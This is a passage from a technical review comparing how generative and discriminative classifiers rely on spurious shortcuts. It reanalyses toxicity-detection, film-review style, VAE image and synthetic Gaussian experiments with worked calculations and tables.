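| Pseudo-generative masked model | 88.6 / 0.0 | 92.3 / 48.3 | 92.1 / 44.2 | 92.5 / 50.0 |

The generative GPT-2 scores below BERT in the worst group at every size. For models trained from scratch, the gap shrinks from 38 points to 16 to 5.5 as the models grow. For the pretrained pair, it is 12 points. With one seed per model, the 5.5-point gap is not much more than noise. The pseudo-generative GPT-2 beats BERT by about ten points at the medium and large sizes but falls behind it when both start from pretrained weights.

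The two smallest models with a worst-group accuracy of zero, the generative GPT-2 and the masked model, did not learn a useful classifier. They have identical scores, including a weighted F1 of 0.833. For each class, F1 combines the share of its examples that the classifier finds with the share of the classifier's predictions of that class that are correct. Weighted F1 averages these scores in proportion to class size. Because 88.6% of the data are non-toxic, a classifier that labels everything non-toxic has the same weighted F1 and an average accuracy of 88.6%. The Amazon team describes the zero as complete failure on the hardest demographic subgroup, but these models almost certainly failed on toxic comments of every kind. The pretrained generative GPT-2 has an average accuracy of 88.3%, slightly lower than that of labeling everything non-toxic.

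### Missed toxic comments or reliance on identity?

The Amazon team interprets the low worst-group scores as stronger reliance on the demographic cue. This interpretation can be checked against the team's own results. Average accuracy determines the total number of errors, and weighted F1 then determines how they divide between missed toxic comments and false alarms. The resulting estimates for the large models, shown below, are accurate to about two points if all three scores come from the same predictions.

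| Large classifier | Toxic comments caught (estimate) | Non-toxic comments flagged (estimate) | Worst group (reported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 50% | 3% | 42.2% |
| Generative GPT-2 | 43% | 4% | 36.7% |
| Pseudo-generative GPT-2 | 60% | 4% | 54.0% |
| Pseudo-generative masked model | 60% | 4% | 44.2% |

All four classifiers flag few harmless comments, so the worst group is almost certainly a group of toxic comments that the classifier misses. The generative GPT-2's accuracy on its worst group is only about 6 points below its accuracy on all toxic comments, compared with about 8 points for BERT and 16 for the masked model. If the generative classifier relied more than BERT on identity mentions, its gap should be larger than BERT's. Instead, it seems to be worse at detecting toxicity across groups. It catches 43% of toxic comments, while the pseudo-generative GPT-2 catches 60% with about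 the same rate of false alarms.

Koh and colleagues designed the benchmark to measure how often toxicity classifiers flag harmless comments because they mention a particular group. Missed toxic comments are also an indirect sign of this shortcut. A classifier that treats a mention of Black people as a sign of toxicity will raise false alarms on harmless comments that mention them and miss fewer of the toxic ones. Among models that Koh and colleagues trained to balance the losses on the two classes, accuracy on non-toxic comments was 92.6% for those mentioning Christians and 72.2% for those mentioning Black people. On toxic comments the order reversed, with 69.2% for Christians and 79.6% for Black people. The shortcut would produce this pattern, although Koh and colleagues caution that labels for some groups may simply be noisier.

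### A style shortcut in film reviews

The Amazon team also added a shortcut to SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. It had Claude Sonnet 3.5 rewrite the sentences in Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English while keeping the sentiment. In one example, a thriller that "delivers a surprising punch" becomes a film that is "lowkey intense and hits different".

In the training data, positive reviews tended to be in Gen Z style and negative ones in Shakespearean style. The team varied the strength of this correlation from 50/50, where style does not predict sentiment, to 90/10. At test time, it assigned the styles at random. The four groups are the combinations of sentiment and style.

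The generative GPT-2 had lower worst-group accuracy than BERT at every strength, and the gap widened as the link grew stronger. At 90/10, its worst-group accuracy was close to zero, compared with about 27% for BERT. The pattern held for all model sizes and amounts of training data.

The widening gap is the study's best evidence that generative text classifiers can depend more on a shortcut than discriminative ones. The gap at 50/50 must have another cause, such as GPT-2 being worse at classifying sentiment. At 90/10, BERT fails too, scoring 27% where random guessing would score 50%. The Amazon team also reports comparable overall accuracy of about 90%, but this figure cannot come from the test set with random styles, because a classifier that scores zero in one of four equal-sized groups can average at most 75%. The 90% presumably comes from sentences with the same mix as the training data,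 where a classifier that used only style would score exactly 90%.

The Amazon team argues that GPT-2 is not just bad at Shakespearean English, because both Shakespearean groups would then suffer equally, whereas only the group that contradicts the training link collapsed. But a weak grasp of the core feature would give the same result as a preference for the shortcut. A model that cannot judge the sentiment of an archaic sentence has little to go on except style, which favours "negative" by nine to one. It would then be right on nearly all the negative Shakespearean sentences and wrong on nearly all the positive ones.

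A generative classifier may also count the style more than once. A perfect model of positive reviews would give the first archaic word a low probability, then raise the probability of further archaic words. The total evidence from style would be nine to one, however long the sentence. An imperfect model may still give each later archaic word a slightly too low probability. If ten such words each multiplied the odds of "negative" by 1.3 (an invented figure), together they would multiply the odds by almost 14. Neither team tested this mechanism, but it would affect a generative text classifier more than a discriminative network with a single output, because the generative score is a sum over all the words.

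### The two protocols side by side

| | Li and colleagues | *Generative vs Discriminative* |
|---|---|---|
| Generative model | Llama-style, 15M and 42M parameters | GPT-2-style, 3.3M to 137M parameters |
| Discriminative baseline | DistilBERT-style encoder, 67M, and a matched autoregressive model | BERT-style encoder in corresponding sizes |
| Pretraining | None | None in three sizes, standard weights in the fourth |
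| Tuning | Sweeps over learning rate, weight decay and dropout | Fixed learning rate of 0.00002 and batch size of 32 |
| Selection metric | Class-balanced accuracy | Weighted F1 |
| Class prior | Equal in the description of the text classifier, but the general algorithm includes p(y) | Equal according to the text, but the formula also adds the label token's log-probability |
| Seeds | One figure per method, without a spread | One seed |
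| Groups | Worst group of the WILDS benchmark | Eight identities, with "Jewish" in place of "other religions" and "gay or lesbian" in place of "LGBTQ" |

Several of these differences do not explain the disagreement. The generative classifier of Li and colleagues reached 61.4% worst-group accuracy, while the Amazon team's medium and large ones reached 27.1% and 36.7%. Model size is not the reason, because Li and colleagues' model lies between those two in size. Pretraining is not the reason either, because the Amazon team found the same ordering of BERT and generative GPT-2 without it. The gap is also too large to come from random seeds, since even the smaller difference of 24.7 points is about seven times the standard deviation between seeds that Koh and colleagues measured for ERM. The change in group definitions probably accounts for a few points, since accuracy on toxic comments in Koh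 and colleagues' class-weighted models ranged only from 69.2% to 79.6% across the eight identities.

### The threshold as the likeliest cause

The class prior is a much more likely explanation. The two generative classifiers differ by about ten points in average accuracy, which suggests that one flags comments far more readily than the other. If a classifier's scores for toxic and non-toxic comments follow two bell curves of equal width, the estimated rates for the Amazon team's large generative GPT-2 put the centres of the curves about 1.6 standard deviations apart. It would then classify about 90% of comments correctly under the empirical prior and about 78% under equal priors. The 90% is close to what went into the estimate, so it isn't evidence for this explanation, but the 78% is close to the 79.8% that Li and colleagues report for a different model. By this calculation, equal priors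 would also raise the share of toxic comments caught from 43% to about 78%, and worst-group accuracy would rise until the non-toxic comments of some identity group became the worst group.

This explanation requires the Amazon team to have used the empirical prior, although the team writes that its rule assumes uniform class priors. Its formula adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the sequence, which begins with the label. If the software scores the label token too, the sum includes the empirical prior, because the model has learned how often each label occurs. The smallest generative model labeled every comment non-toxic, which fits this reading. Under equal priors, it would do that only if it found every toxic comment more probable after the non-toxic token than after the toxic one. Under the empirical prior, it would do that as long as no comment's text favored "toxic" by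 more than 7.8 to one. Poor training of the rarer toxic token could also produce the constant answer, so the explanation remains an inference.

The selection metric works in the same direction. A classifier with 79.8% average accuracy, like the one Li and colleagues report, has a weighted F1 of at most about 0.83 on this dataset, no higher than the 0.833 from labelling every comment non-toxic. The Amazon team selects checkpoints by weighted F1, so it would have no reason to keep such a model. Li and colleagues select by class-balanced accuracy, which is only 50% for that constant answer and at least 72% for their model, if it catches as many toxic comments overall as its worst-group score suggests. The Amazon team's rule thus favours checkpoints that flag few comments, while Li and colleagues' rule favours checkpoints that catch toxic ones. Neither team reports scores under the other's rule,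 so how much this changed the results is unknown.

Neither the prior nor the selection metric explains why the two studies disagree about pseudo-generative models. Li and colleagues' label-last model with the p(x) objective scored 35.4% in the worst group, while the Amazon team's version scored 52.9% and 54.0% at the medium and large sizes. Average accuracy was nearly the same, between 91.6% and 92.1%, and both models learn the class frequencies from the training data. Label-first leads by 26 points in Li and colleagues' study, but label-last leads by 17 to 26 points in the Amazon team's. Tuning could be responsible, since the Amazon team used one small learning rate, typical of fine-tuning, for every text model, while Li and colleagues searched over several. This is conjecture, as is any explanation based on the details of GPT-2 and Llama.

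A threshold sweep, which requires no new training, could test whether the gain that Li and colleagues report comes from flagging more comments. If the generative classifier had the higher worst-group accuracy at the same average accuracy, the gain would instead reflect something the model learned. A sweep would also help to interpret the CelebA results.

The Amazon team treats the CivilComments and SST-2 results only as supporting evidence. BERT and GPT-2 differ in size, pretraining and how they read text, so the team bases its causal claim on simulated data, where it could match the models more closely.

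### What ordinary text datasets add

Studies without any shift make the low average accuracy on CivilComments less surprising. Yogatama, Dyer and colleagues (2017), in *Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks*, compared the two kinds of classifier using LSTMs, an older type of sequence network. The discriminative version was more accurate on all six full datasets, with 92.1% against 90.6% on news topics and 59.6% against 52.7% on reviews rated from one to five stars (compared with a generative model that shares its parameters across classes). With 5 to 1,000 examples per class, the generative version was more accurate in almost all cases on five of the six datasets. They set the class prior p(y) to the label frequencies in the training data, so a different prior cannot explain the accuracy gap.

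*Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by much of the same Amazon team, made the same comparison with transformers trained from scratch on nine datasets. The 12-layer generative model beat the encoder when there were few labelled examples, but its advantage shrank as the data grew, and the encoder had the higher weighted F1 on the full datasets. The label-last model was generally better than the label-first one when there was plenty of data, but worse and more variable when there was little.

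CivilComments has more than fifty times as many training examples as Waterbirds, enough that generative text classifiers tend to lose to discriminative ones. The amount of data per class may partly explain why the generative classifier did so well on Waterbirds and had such poor average performance on CivilComments. Nobody has tested this by training both kinds on smaller samples of CivilComments and measuring worst-group performance. Kasa and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to distribution shift.

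They also tested robustness to randomly deleted or replaced words. The 12-layer encoder lost 10% of its weighted F1 when about 51% of the tokens were deleted, and the generative model lost as much at about 38%. When tokens were replaced, the figures were about 32% and 29%. The label-last model was the most sensitive to replacement, at 22%, although this type of model did best in the worst group of CivilComments in the Amazon team's later tests, when trained from scratch at the larger sizes.

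## Variational autoencoders and synthetic brain scans

On CivilComments, nobody knows how much evidence of toxicity an identity mention carries, so a low worst-group score has several possible explanations. Experimenters who add the shortcut themselves know its strength and can remove or reverse it at test time. *Generative vs Discriminative* does this with the style of film reviews.

In *Chroma-VAE*, Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) ran such experiments on images and concluded that generative models alone do not prevent shortcut learning. Li and colleagues later claimed that class-conditional generative models can avoid it because they model all features, both core and spurious. The teams mostly tested different kinds of model, so their claims conflict less than they seem to.

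### What the VAE classifiers model

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks. The encoder turns an image x into a short list of numbers z, called the latent code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from z. In Li and colleagues' study a VAE only compressed the images for the diffusion model, whereas here the VAE is the generative model. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the image:

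log p(x) ≥ (average of log p(x|z) over codes z from the encoder) − KL

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the encoder's codes for this image depart from a standard bell curve, so it penalizes storing information in the code.

Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues count two designs as generative classifiers. One is the class-conditional model p(x|y) p(y), the kind that Li and colleagues tested. The other is a hybrid, p(x) p(y|x), which attaches a small classifier network to the latent code and trains everything together:

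loss = −(lower bound on log p(x)) − λ log p(y|x)

The multiplier λ keeps the image term from outweighing the label term. Most of their experiments use the hybrid, because they want a single latent code shared by all classes. But the hybrid predicts the label directly and never applies Bayes' rule, so it is a discriminative classifier with an extra generative objective. It resembles the language model that Li and colleagues trained to predict a comment first and then its label, which did no better than a purely discriminative one. If the VAE hybrid also relies on shortcuts, the two teams' results agree.

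### Coloured digits and a blue patch

ColoredMNIST consists of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but the experimenters flip 25% of the labels at random, so a classifier that uses only the digit can reach at most 75% accuracy. In training, the colour agrees with the label 90% of the time. The adversarial test set reverses the link between colour and label.

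In the other experiment, the task is to recognise blond hair in CelebA, and the shortcut is a blue square of 10 by 10 pixels that appears in 90% of the blond training images. There are three test sets: one with the square on every blond person, one with no squares, and one with the square on everyone who is not blond.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The separate classifier in the fourth row learns from the codes of a VAE trained without labels.

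| Model | Digits, training mix | Digits, colour reversed | Faces, patch on blond | Faces, no patch | Faces, patch on non-blond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference without the shortcut | 60.8 | 65.6 | 95.6 | 94.6 | 92.1 |
| Ordinary classifier | 87.8 | 17.8 | 99.8 | 90.9 | 4.5 |
| Hybrid VAE | 89.0 | 13.2 | 99.7 | 89.5 | 4.7 |
| VAE, then separate classifier | 89.7 | 11.4 | 99.6 | 91.5 | 9.9 |
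| Class-conditional VAE | – | – | 93.5 | 61.2 | 4.0 |
| Just Train Twice | 63.2 | 63.8 | 99.6 | 92.8 | 6.5 |

Both forms of VAE with a label classifier still relied on the shortcut. On the digits, both did worse than the ordinary classifier once the colour reversed. This supports the claim that learning to reconstruct an image does not stop a classifier from relying on the shortcut.

We can learn much less about inductive bias from these results, because a perfect model of the training data would fail these tests too. In ColoredMNIST's training data, the colour gives nine-to-one odds for a label and the digit only three-to-one. When they conflict, Bayes' rule favours the colour by three to one, so the ideal classifier follows the colour on every image. It scores 90% in training and 10% when the test set reverses the link between colour and label. The VAE classifiers come closer to this ideal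 than the ordinary classifier does. To do well after the reversal, a model has to discard information that was useful in training.

The blue patch is a more extreme case. As Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues describe the data, no training image of a non-blond person has a patch, so a perfect class-conditional model would treat a patch as conclusive proof of blond hair and misclassify every patched non-blond face. Waterbirds differs from both tests because the bird itself nearly determines the label, and 56 training images show waterbirds on land. A generative model can therefore benefit from learning the core feature well on Waterbirds.

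### The class-conditional result

Only one row of the table, for the class-conditional VAE, tests the kind of classifier that Li and colleagues recommend, and its results are hard to accept. The first two face tests use the same unpatched images of non-blond people, so a fixed classifier must label them the same way both times. The ordinary classifier's accuracy falls by 86 points when the non-blond faces gain a patch, so those faces must make up at least 86% of the test set. The class-conditional VAE scores 93.5% in the first test, so non-blond faces that it labels correctly must make up at least about 80% of the set. It should therefore score at least about 80% in the second test too, but the paper reports 61.2%.

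Either the row contains an error or the experimenters tested this model on a different mix of images. They do not describe how they built the model or computed its class scores. If it resembled their other VAEs for faces, it had an encoder with four convolutional layers and a 128-dimensional latent code. The diffusion model of Li and colleagues is far larger, so a failure of the small VAE would be weak evidence about it even if the figures were consistent.

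### Why a narrow code favours the shortcut

The more lasting contribution of *Chroma-VAE* is its explanation of which features a network stores when it has limited capacity. A network that has to compress an image and still predict its label will favor features that take few bits and predict well. Recording whether the blue patch is present takes at most one bit, which is less than describing hair takes.

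Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on the patched faces. They trained an ordinary classifier, froze it, then trained a separate decoder to rebuild the image from the classifier's hidden layer. The decoder reproduced the patch sharply but the faces poorly, and its reconstructions of images with a patch showed much the same face. The hidden layer had therefore kept the shortcut but lost most of the other information in the image.

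They also varied the width of the hidden layer between 4, 32 and 128 units and used Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions behind a prediction. The narrowest network's heatmap was the most concentrated on the patch, while the wider networks' heatmaps also highlighted other parts of the image. The published heatmaps show a single test image, so they are only weak evidence that capacity affects how much a network learns besides the shortcut.

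### Isolating the shortcut

Chroma-VAE turns this preference into a remedy, in two stages.

1. Divide the latent code into two parts, z₁ and z₂.
2. Train the encoder, decoder and a classifier together. The decoder reads both parts, but the classifier reads only z₁.
3. Discard that classifier and freeze the encoder.
4. Train a new classifier on z₂ alone and use it for prediction.

In the first stage, the label loss pushes the shortcut into z₁, while z₂ encodes whatever else is needed for reconstruction. The loss does not prevent z₂ from encoding the shortcut too. The shortcut probably stays out of z₂ because the decoder already gets it from z₁, and a second copy would raise the KL penalty without improving the reconstruction.

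The experimenters checked the separation by replacing one part of the code with random noise and decoding the result. When they kept z₁ and randomized z₂, the decoder produced varied faces that all had the patch. When they kept z₂ and randomized z₁, the faces resembled the original, including the blond hair, and only occasionally had a patch.

The new classifier scored 72.4% on the colour-reversed digits, close to the 75% ceiling, and 87.2% on faces with the patch reversed, where the ordinary classifier scored 4.5%. A classifier using z₁ scored 14.5% and 6.0% on the same tests, which confirms that z₁ encoded the shortcut.

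The method's performance depends on how the code is divided between z₁ and z₂. When z₁ made up three quarters of the code on the digits, it encoded the digit's shape as well as its colour, leaving z₂ with little information for classification. Raising the weight on the KL term, a common way to make VAEs separate the factors in their data, also lowered accuracy on the reversed digits, to 62.8% at ten times the normal weight and to 49.4%, about chance, at a hundred times. The experimenters suggest that colour and digit are hard to separate this way because both are correlated with the label and therefore with each other.

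The approach assumes that the shortcut is simpler than the core feature. If the core feature were simpler, the procedure would move it into z₁ and train the final classifier on the remainder. Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge that a shortcut may take a lot of information to encode, and give the backgrounds in Waterbirds as an example. They did not test on Waterbirds, where the diffusion classifier later had its largest gain.

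### Larger benchmarks

They did test four larger tasks. Each cell gives average accuracy and then worst-group accuracy, in percent.

| Task (shortcut) | Ordinary classifier | Just Train Twice | Chroma-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond (gender) | 64.2 / 29.4 | 65.3 / 28.3 | 82.0 / 54.4 |
| CelebA, attractive (smiling) | 62.5 / 21.5 | 64.7 / 30.0 | 66.9 / 53.1 |
| Dominoes, coat or dress (digit 0 or 1) | 50.4 / 0.6 | 50.6 / 0.8 | 78.5 / 73.8 |
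| Chest X-rays, pneumonia (hospital) | 85.0 / 10.3 | 64.2 / 52.3 | 59.9 / 57.8 |

In the first three tasks, the experimenters removed both minority groups from the training data, so the shortcut predicts the label perfectly. In CelebA, for example, it is impossible to tell from the training images whether the label means hair colour or gender, so a method can succeed only by relying on an assumption about which feature matters. Just Train Twice learns from misclassified minority examples, and this training data has none. The 54.4% on CelebA is therefore not comparable with the 69.4% of the diffusion classifier, whose training set included 1,387 blond men.

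The table has no row for a plain VAE or a class-conditional model, so it is evidence about Chroma-VAE as a remedy for shortcuts, not about whether generative classifiers take them. As a remedy, Chroma-VAE is now of historical interest, because the method in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* has since handled the same perfect correlation on Waterbirds, though with pretrained models.

Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues proposed replacing the VAE with a diffusion model. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) uses diffusion models against shortcuts, but to generate training images. It reports that a diffusion model trained on images whose features always occur together can, at certain stages of training, generate combinations absent from its training data. The method then trains a group of classifiers to disagree on these images, so that they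 rely on different features. Generating such an image does not show that the diffusion model would classify it correctly, as with the blond man in Li and colleagues' late samples.

### Brain scans with a known disease

Planted shortcuts are more useful in medical imaging than in most fields because the real shortcut is often unknown. Stanley, Wilms and Forkert (2023) argue in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in medical imaging AI* that a method that narrows the gap between patient groups on real scans may not correct the cause of that gap, and may fail on patients from elsewhere. Their simulator, SimBA (Simulated Bias in Artificial Medical Images), generates synthetic brain scans with disease effects and sources of bias that the researcher controls.

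"Does a diffusion-based generative classifier avoid shortcut learning in medical image analysis?" directly addresses Li and colleagues' question. It is listed in the proceedings of SPIE's *Medical Imaging 2025*, a conference held in San Diego that February. The subtitle describes it as an initial investigation using synthetic neuroimaging data. The contents list gives no abstract, design or result, so the listing is not evidence for either answer. SimBA would be a natural source for the scans, but the title does not confirm it.

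*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) has the nearest published design with full controls, but it tests only discriminative networks. It adds synthetic shortcuts to medical images so that the shortcuts match the label in 100% of the training data. It then tests models on images with shortcuts spread equally over the classes, images with no shortcuts, and images from other sources. A model that fails only on the first set relies on the shortcut, and one that fails on all three has not learned the disease. The same tests would work unchanged for a generative classifier.

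Favero et al. (2025), in *Conditional Diffusion Models Are Medical Image Classifiers That Provide Explainability and Uncertainty*, found diffusion classifiers competitive with the best discriminative classifiers on real medical images, namely chest X-rays from CheXpert and photographs of skin lesions. However, a classifier can be accurate on the original data while relying heavily on a shortcut, as the ordinary classifier's 99.8% accuracy on the patched faces shows.

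### From planted shortcuts to real ones

With a planted shortcut, a researcher can calculate what an ideal classifier would do, as in the ColoredMNIST example, and can show a model the same face with and without the patch. Neither is possible on Camelyon17, because nobody has labelled the features that change between hospitals. A researcher can also vary the strength of a planted shortcut to find how strong it must be before a generative classifier fails. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published such an experiment for a large class-conditional image model.

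Shortcuts in real brain scans are harder to isolate than an artificial one such as a blue square. In *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network could identify the site from the scan alone, before and after correcting for differences in intensity. They used 1,880 scans from 41 sites, originally collected for Parkinson's disease classification. In a related Parkinson's project described in MIDAS's *Parkinson’s Classification and the Hidden Traps of Multi-Site Data*, finding the bias required an MRI physicist, who could explain how scanner settings leave traces in the images, and clinicians, who knew which brain regions should matter. Preparing the images can also add shortcuts, and *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) attributes one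 to the routine removal of the skull from scans.

A simulator contains only the biases that its designers thought of, and they also decide how visible the disease is. A classifier relies more on a shortcut the harder the core feature, here the disease, is to learn relative to that shortcut. A generative classifier could therefore pass a test with a conspicuous simulated disease and fail on real scans, where early disease is subtle.

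On the planted patch, Chroma-VAE came within five points of a classifier trained without the shortcut. But its worst-group accuracy on chest X-rays was 57.8%, less than eight points above guessing. In the X-ray data, 90% of the images from one hospital source were negative and 90% from the other were positive. Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the low average accuracy on the X-rays to the VAE, which probably models the images too poorly to preserve signs of pneumonia.

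## Simulated data where the right answer is known

A researcher who adds a blue square to photographs of faces controls the shortcut but not the faces. In simulated data, a few formulas generate every feature, so researchers can write down the best possible classifier and measure how far a trained model falls short of it. Li and colleagues found in one such simulation that the generative classifier avoided the shortcut, but *Generative vs Discriminative* used almost the same formulas and found the opposite.

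### The Gaussian model

Li and colleagues use two equally common classes, y = −1 and y = +1. Write N(m, v) for a bell curve with mean m and variance v. Each example has three kinds of feature:

- The core feature comes from N(y, σ²), so it centres on +1 in one class and −1 in the other.
- The spurious feature takes only two values. It equals yB with probability 0.9 and −yB otherwise, where B sets its size.
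- The remaining d − 2 features are noise from N(0, σ²_noise), with no relation to the class.

In the main setting σ is 0.15, so the core feature has the wrong sign in about one in 76 billion examples. A classifier that used only this feature would be almost perfect.

The design combines two earlier ones. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the division into core, spurious and noise features. The two-valued shortcut follows *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020), where it was meant as a minimal version of photographs in which cows stand on grass and camels on sand.

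Li and colleagues compare two linear classifiers on these data. Each multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the class from the sign of the sum. Sanghavi (2025) points out in *Generative Models for Classification* that the two differ only in how they learn the weights.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), the generative classifier, models each class as a Gaussian with its own mean and assumes that both classes share a covariance matrix. Li and colleagues preferred LDA to naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent, because rotating the axes doesn't change LDA's predictions.

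Logistic regression, the discriminative classifier, models p(y|x) directly. Li and colleagues trained it without a penalty on large weights. If a linear boundary separates the training classes perfectly, the weights grow without limit, but their direction converges to that of the maximum-margin boundary, the one that stays as far as possible from the closest training example.

### The LDA weights with unlimited data

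LDA's weights are the difference between the class means, multiplied by the inverse of the shared covariance matrix. The features here are all independent within a class, so each feature's weight is its difference in means divided by its variance.

1. The core feature has means of +1 and −1 and variance σ², so its weight is 2/σ².
2. The spurious feature has mean 0.9yB − 0.1yB = 0.8yB, so the means differ by 1.6B. Its variance is B² − (0.8B)² = 0.36B². Its weight is 1.6B / 0.36B² = 4.44/B.
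3. The noise features have the same mean in both classes, so their weight is zero.

The spurious feature is always B or −B, so it adds +4.44 or −4.44 to the score, whatever the size of B. The correct amount is smaller. A value of +B is nine times as likely in class +1 as in class −1, so Bayes' rule gives

log-odds of class +1 = 2x_core/σ² + ln 9 × (x_spu/B)

and ln 9 is only 2.20. The table compares the two rules for B = 1. Accuracies are percentages, and the last row is a rule that ignores the shortcut.

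| σ | Rule | Core weight | Spurious weight | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | LDA | 88.9 | 4.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.15 | True Bayes rule | 88.9 | 2.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.6 | LDA | 5.6 | 4.4 | 99.9 | 63.1 | 96.2 |
| 0.6 | True Bayes rule | 5.6 | 2.2 | 99.0 | 84.3 | 97.5 |
| 0.6 | Core feature only | 5.6 | 0 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 95.2 |

A minority example of class +1 has a spurious feature of −1. With σ = 0.6, its LDA score is 5.56 × x_core − 4.44, so LDA classifies it correctly only if the core feature exceeds 0.8. The core feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.6, so this happens 63% of the time. Under the true rule, the core feature only has to exceed 0.40, which happens 84% of the time. With σ = 0.15, the LDA threshold is 0.05, more than six standard deviations below the mean, so the shortcut causes almost no errors.

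LDA gives the shortcut twice its proper weight because it models the shortcut's two isolated values as a bell curve with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.6. Under this model, a minority example is three standard deviations from the centre of its own class but only a third of a standard deviation from the centre of the other class. LDA therefore computes odds of 85 to 1 from the shortcut, when the true odds are 9 to 1.

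### Why unlimited data removes the difference

Generative and discriminative classifiers reach the same p(y|x) if the data are unlimited and the model can represent the true distribution. Any difference between them must come from finite data, a model that cannot fit the distribution, or the way training picks one of many solutions that fit equally well.

In this simulation the true log-odds are a weighted sum of the features, so logistic regression can represent them, but LDA generally cannot recover them. With σ = 0.6 and enough data, logistic regression would converge to the true Bayes rule and reach 84% minority accuracy, compared with 63% for LDA.

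Learning the true Bayes rule would not give either kind of classifier the best accuracy on minority examples. That rule maximises average accuracy on the training distribution, but it scores 11 points lower on minority examples than the rule that ignores the shortcut.

Li and colleagues conclude that generative classifiers are biased towards features that consistently agree with the label. With unlimited data, this bias follows from Bayes' rule, and a well-fitted discriminative model shares it. Both give the core feature a weight of 2/σ², which is larger when the feature is less variable. Any advantage specific to generative classifiers must therefore appear in small samples.

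Ng and Jordan's 2001 paper *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* compared logistic regression, which is discriminative, with naive Bayes, which is generative. Logistic regression had the lower error with unlimited training data, but naive Bayes could approach its own, higher limit with far fewer examples, so either could be more accurate depending on the sample size.

### Small samples: memorising through the noise

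Li and colleagues compared LDA and logistic regression with 1,026 features, a noise variance of 0.36 and σ = 0.15, over 25 random seeds. The two methods had about the same average accuracy, but LDA was almost equally accurate on majority and minority examples, while logistic regression had a large gap between the groups. LDA put almost no weight on the shortcut with as few as 16 training examples, whereas logistic regression kept significant weight on it until it had thousands. Logistic regression also put more weight on the noise features.

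Logistic regression can use the shortcut even when the core feature is enough, and it is not obvious why. Nagarajan and colleagues make the puzzle precise with a dataset of four points, one per group, in which the core feature is exactly +1 or −1. One would expect the maximum-margin boundary to ignore the shortcut in this dataset. They also trained a maximum-margin classifier on real handwritten digits (0–4 against 5–9) with an added two-valued feature. The digits alone separated the classes, but as they strengthened the link between the added feature and the class in training, accuracy on data with the link reversed fell steadily.

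Noise features can explain why training produces a classifier that relies on the shortcut. The maximum-margin boundary has the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. With many noise features, each example has its own nearly unique noise pattern, so a classifier can fit one example by putting weight on that pattern without changing its answers on others. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) call this memorisation. In their model, the core feature is noisier than the shortcut. A classifier that uses the shortcut has to memorise only the minority examples, while one that uses the core feature has to memorise a constant fraction of all examples. When minority examples are rare enough, the shortcut classifier needs smaller weights, so training converges to it.

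They also prove a version of this. If majority examples outnumber minority examples by at least 2,000 to 1 in the training data, the shortcut is clean enough and there are enough noise features, then with high probability the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of its worst group. In a comparable setting with no noise features and extra weight on the minority examples, logistic regression misclassifies less than a quarter of that group.

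In Li and colleagues' simulation, the core feature is almost perfect, so the same effect has a slightly different cause. The core feature has size 1, but the noise features together have a squared length of about 368. Small weights spread over the noise can therefore fit each training example with a smaller weight norm than a large weight on the core feature can. The classifier uses every source of evidence a little, in proportion to how much that source reduces the need for memorisation, and the shortcut helps with nine examples in ten.

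We can roughly estimate the size of the effect for 32 training examples, 29 of them in the majority, by treating the noise patterns as exactly perpendicular to each other and ignoring the spread of the core feature in training.

| Maximum-margin classifier | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut unavailable | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Shortcut of size B = 1 | 81% | 54% | 78% |
| Shortcut of size B = 2 | 97% | 18% | 89% |

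With B = 1, the shortcut gets about four fifths as much weight as the core feature. Using it raises average accuracy by nine points but lowers minority accuracy almost to chance. When B is doubled, the shortcut needs only half the weight to move the score by the same amount, and minority accuracy collapses. This agrees with Li and colleagues' observation that logistic regression reaches good average accuracy only by relying on the shortcut.

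Puli, Zhang and colleagues reach a similar diagnosis in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023). They also give the model a perfectly reliable feature, but with ordinary training the model still classifies the majority by the shortcut and overfits the rest. The final training loss was around 10⁻⁹, so optimisation had not failed. They attribute the result to ordinary training's bias towards the maximum-margin solution.

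LDA's good small-sample result is harder to explain. LDA inverts the covariance matrix, and with 1,026 features that matrix has more than half a million distinct entries. Sixteen examples are too few to determine them, so the estimated matrix has no inverse. Li and colleagues do not say how they dealt with this.

The choice of remedy affects the result. One common remedy adds a tiny constant to every variance. As the constant shrinks, LDA picks the direction along which all training examples of a class receive the same score. The maximum-margin classifier does nearly the same when noise features far outnumber examples, because almost every training example lies exactly on the margin. With this remedy, the two methods would therefore use the shortcut about equally. They did not in Li and colleagues' simulations, so the simulations presumably used a different remedy, and LDA's small-sample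 advantage may come as much from that remedy as from the generative objective.

The advantage also depends on the core feature. When Li and colleagues raised σ from 0.15 to 0.6, LDA did consistently worse than logistic regression, both on average and on the minority. They attribute the reversal to the less consistent core feature. The large-sample weights suggest a more specific cause. LDA overstates the shortcut's evidence by the same 2.2 points of log-odds in both settings, but the core feature outweighs this error only when σ = 0.15. A generative classifier that modelled the shortcut as two separate values would not make the error.

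### The phase diagrams

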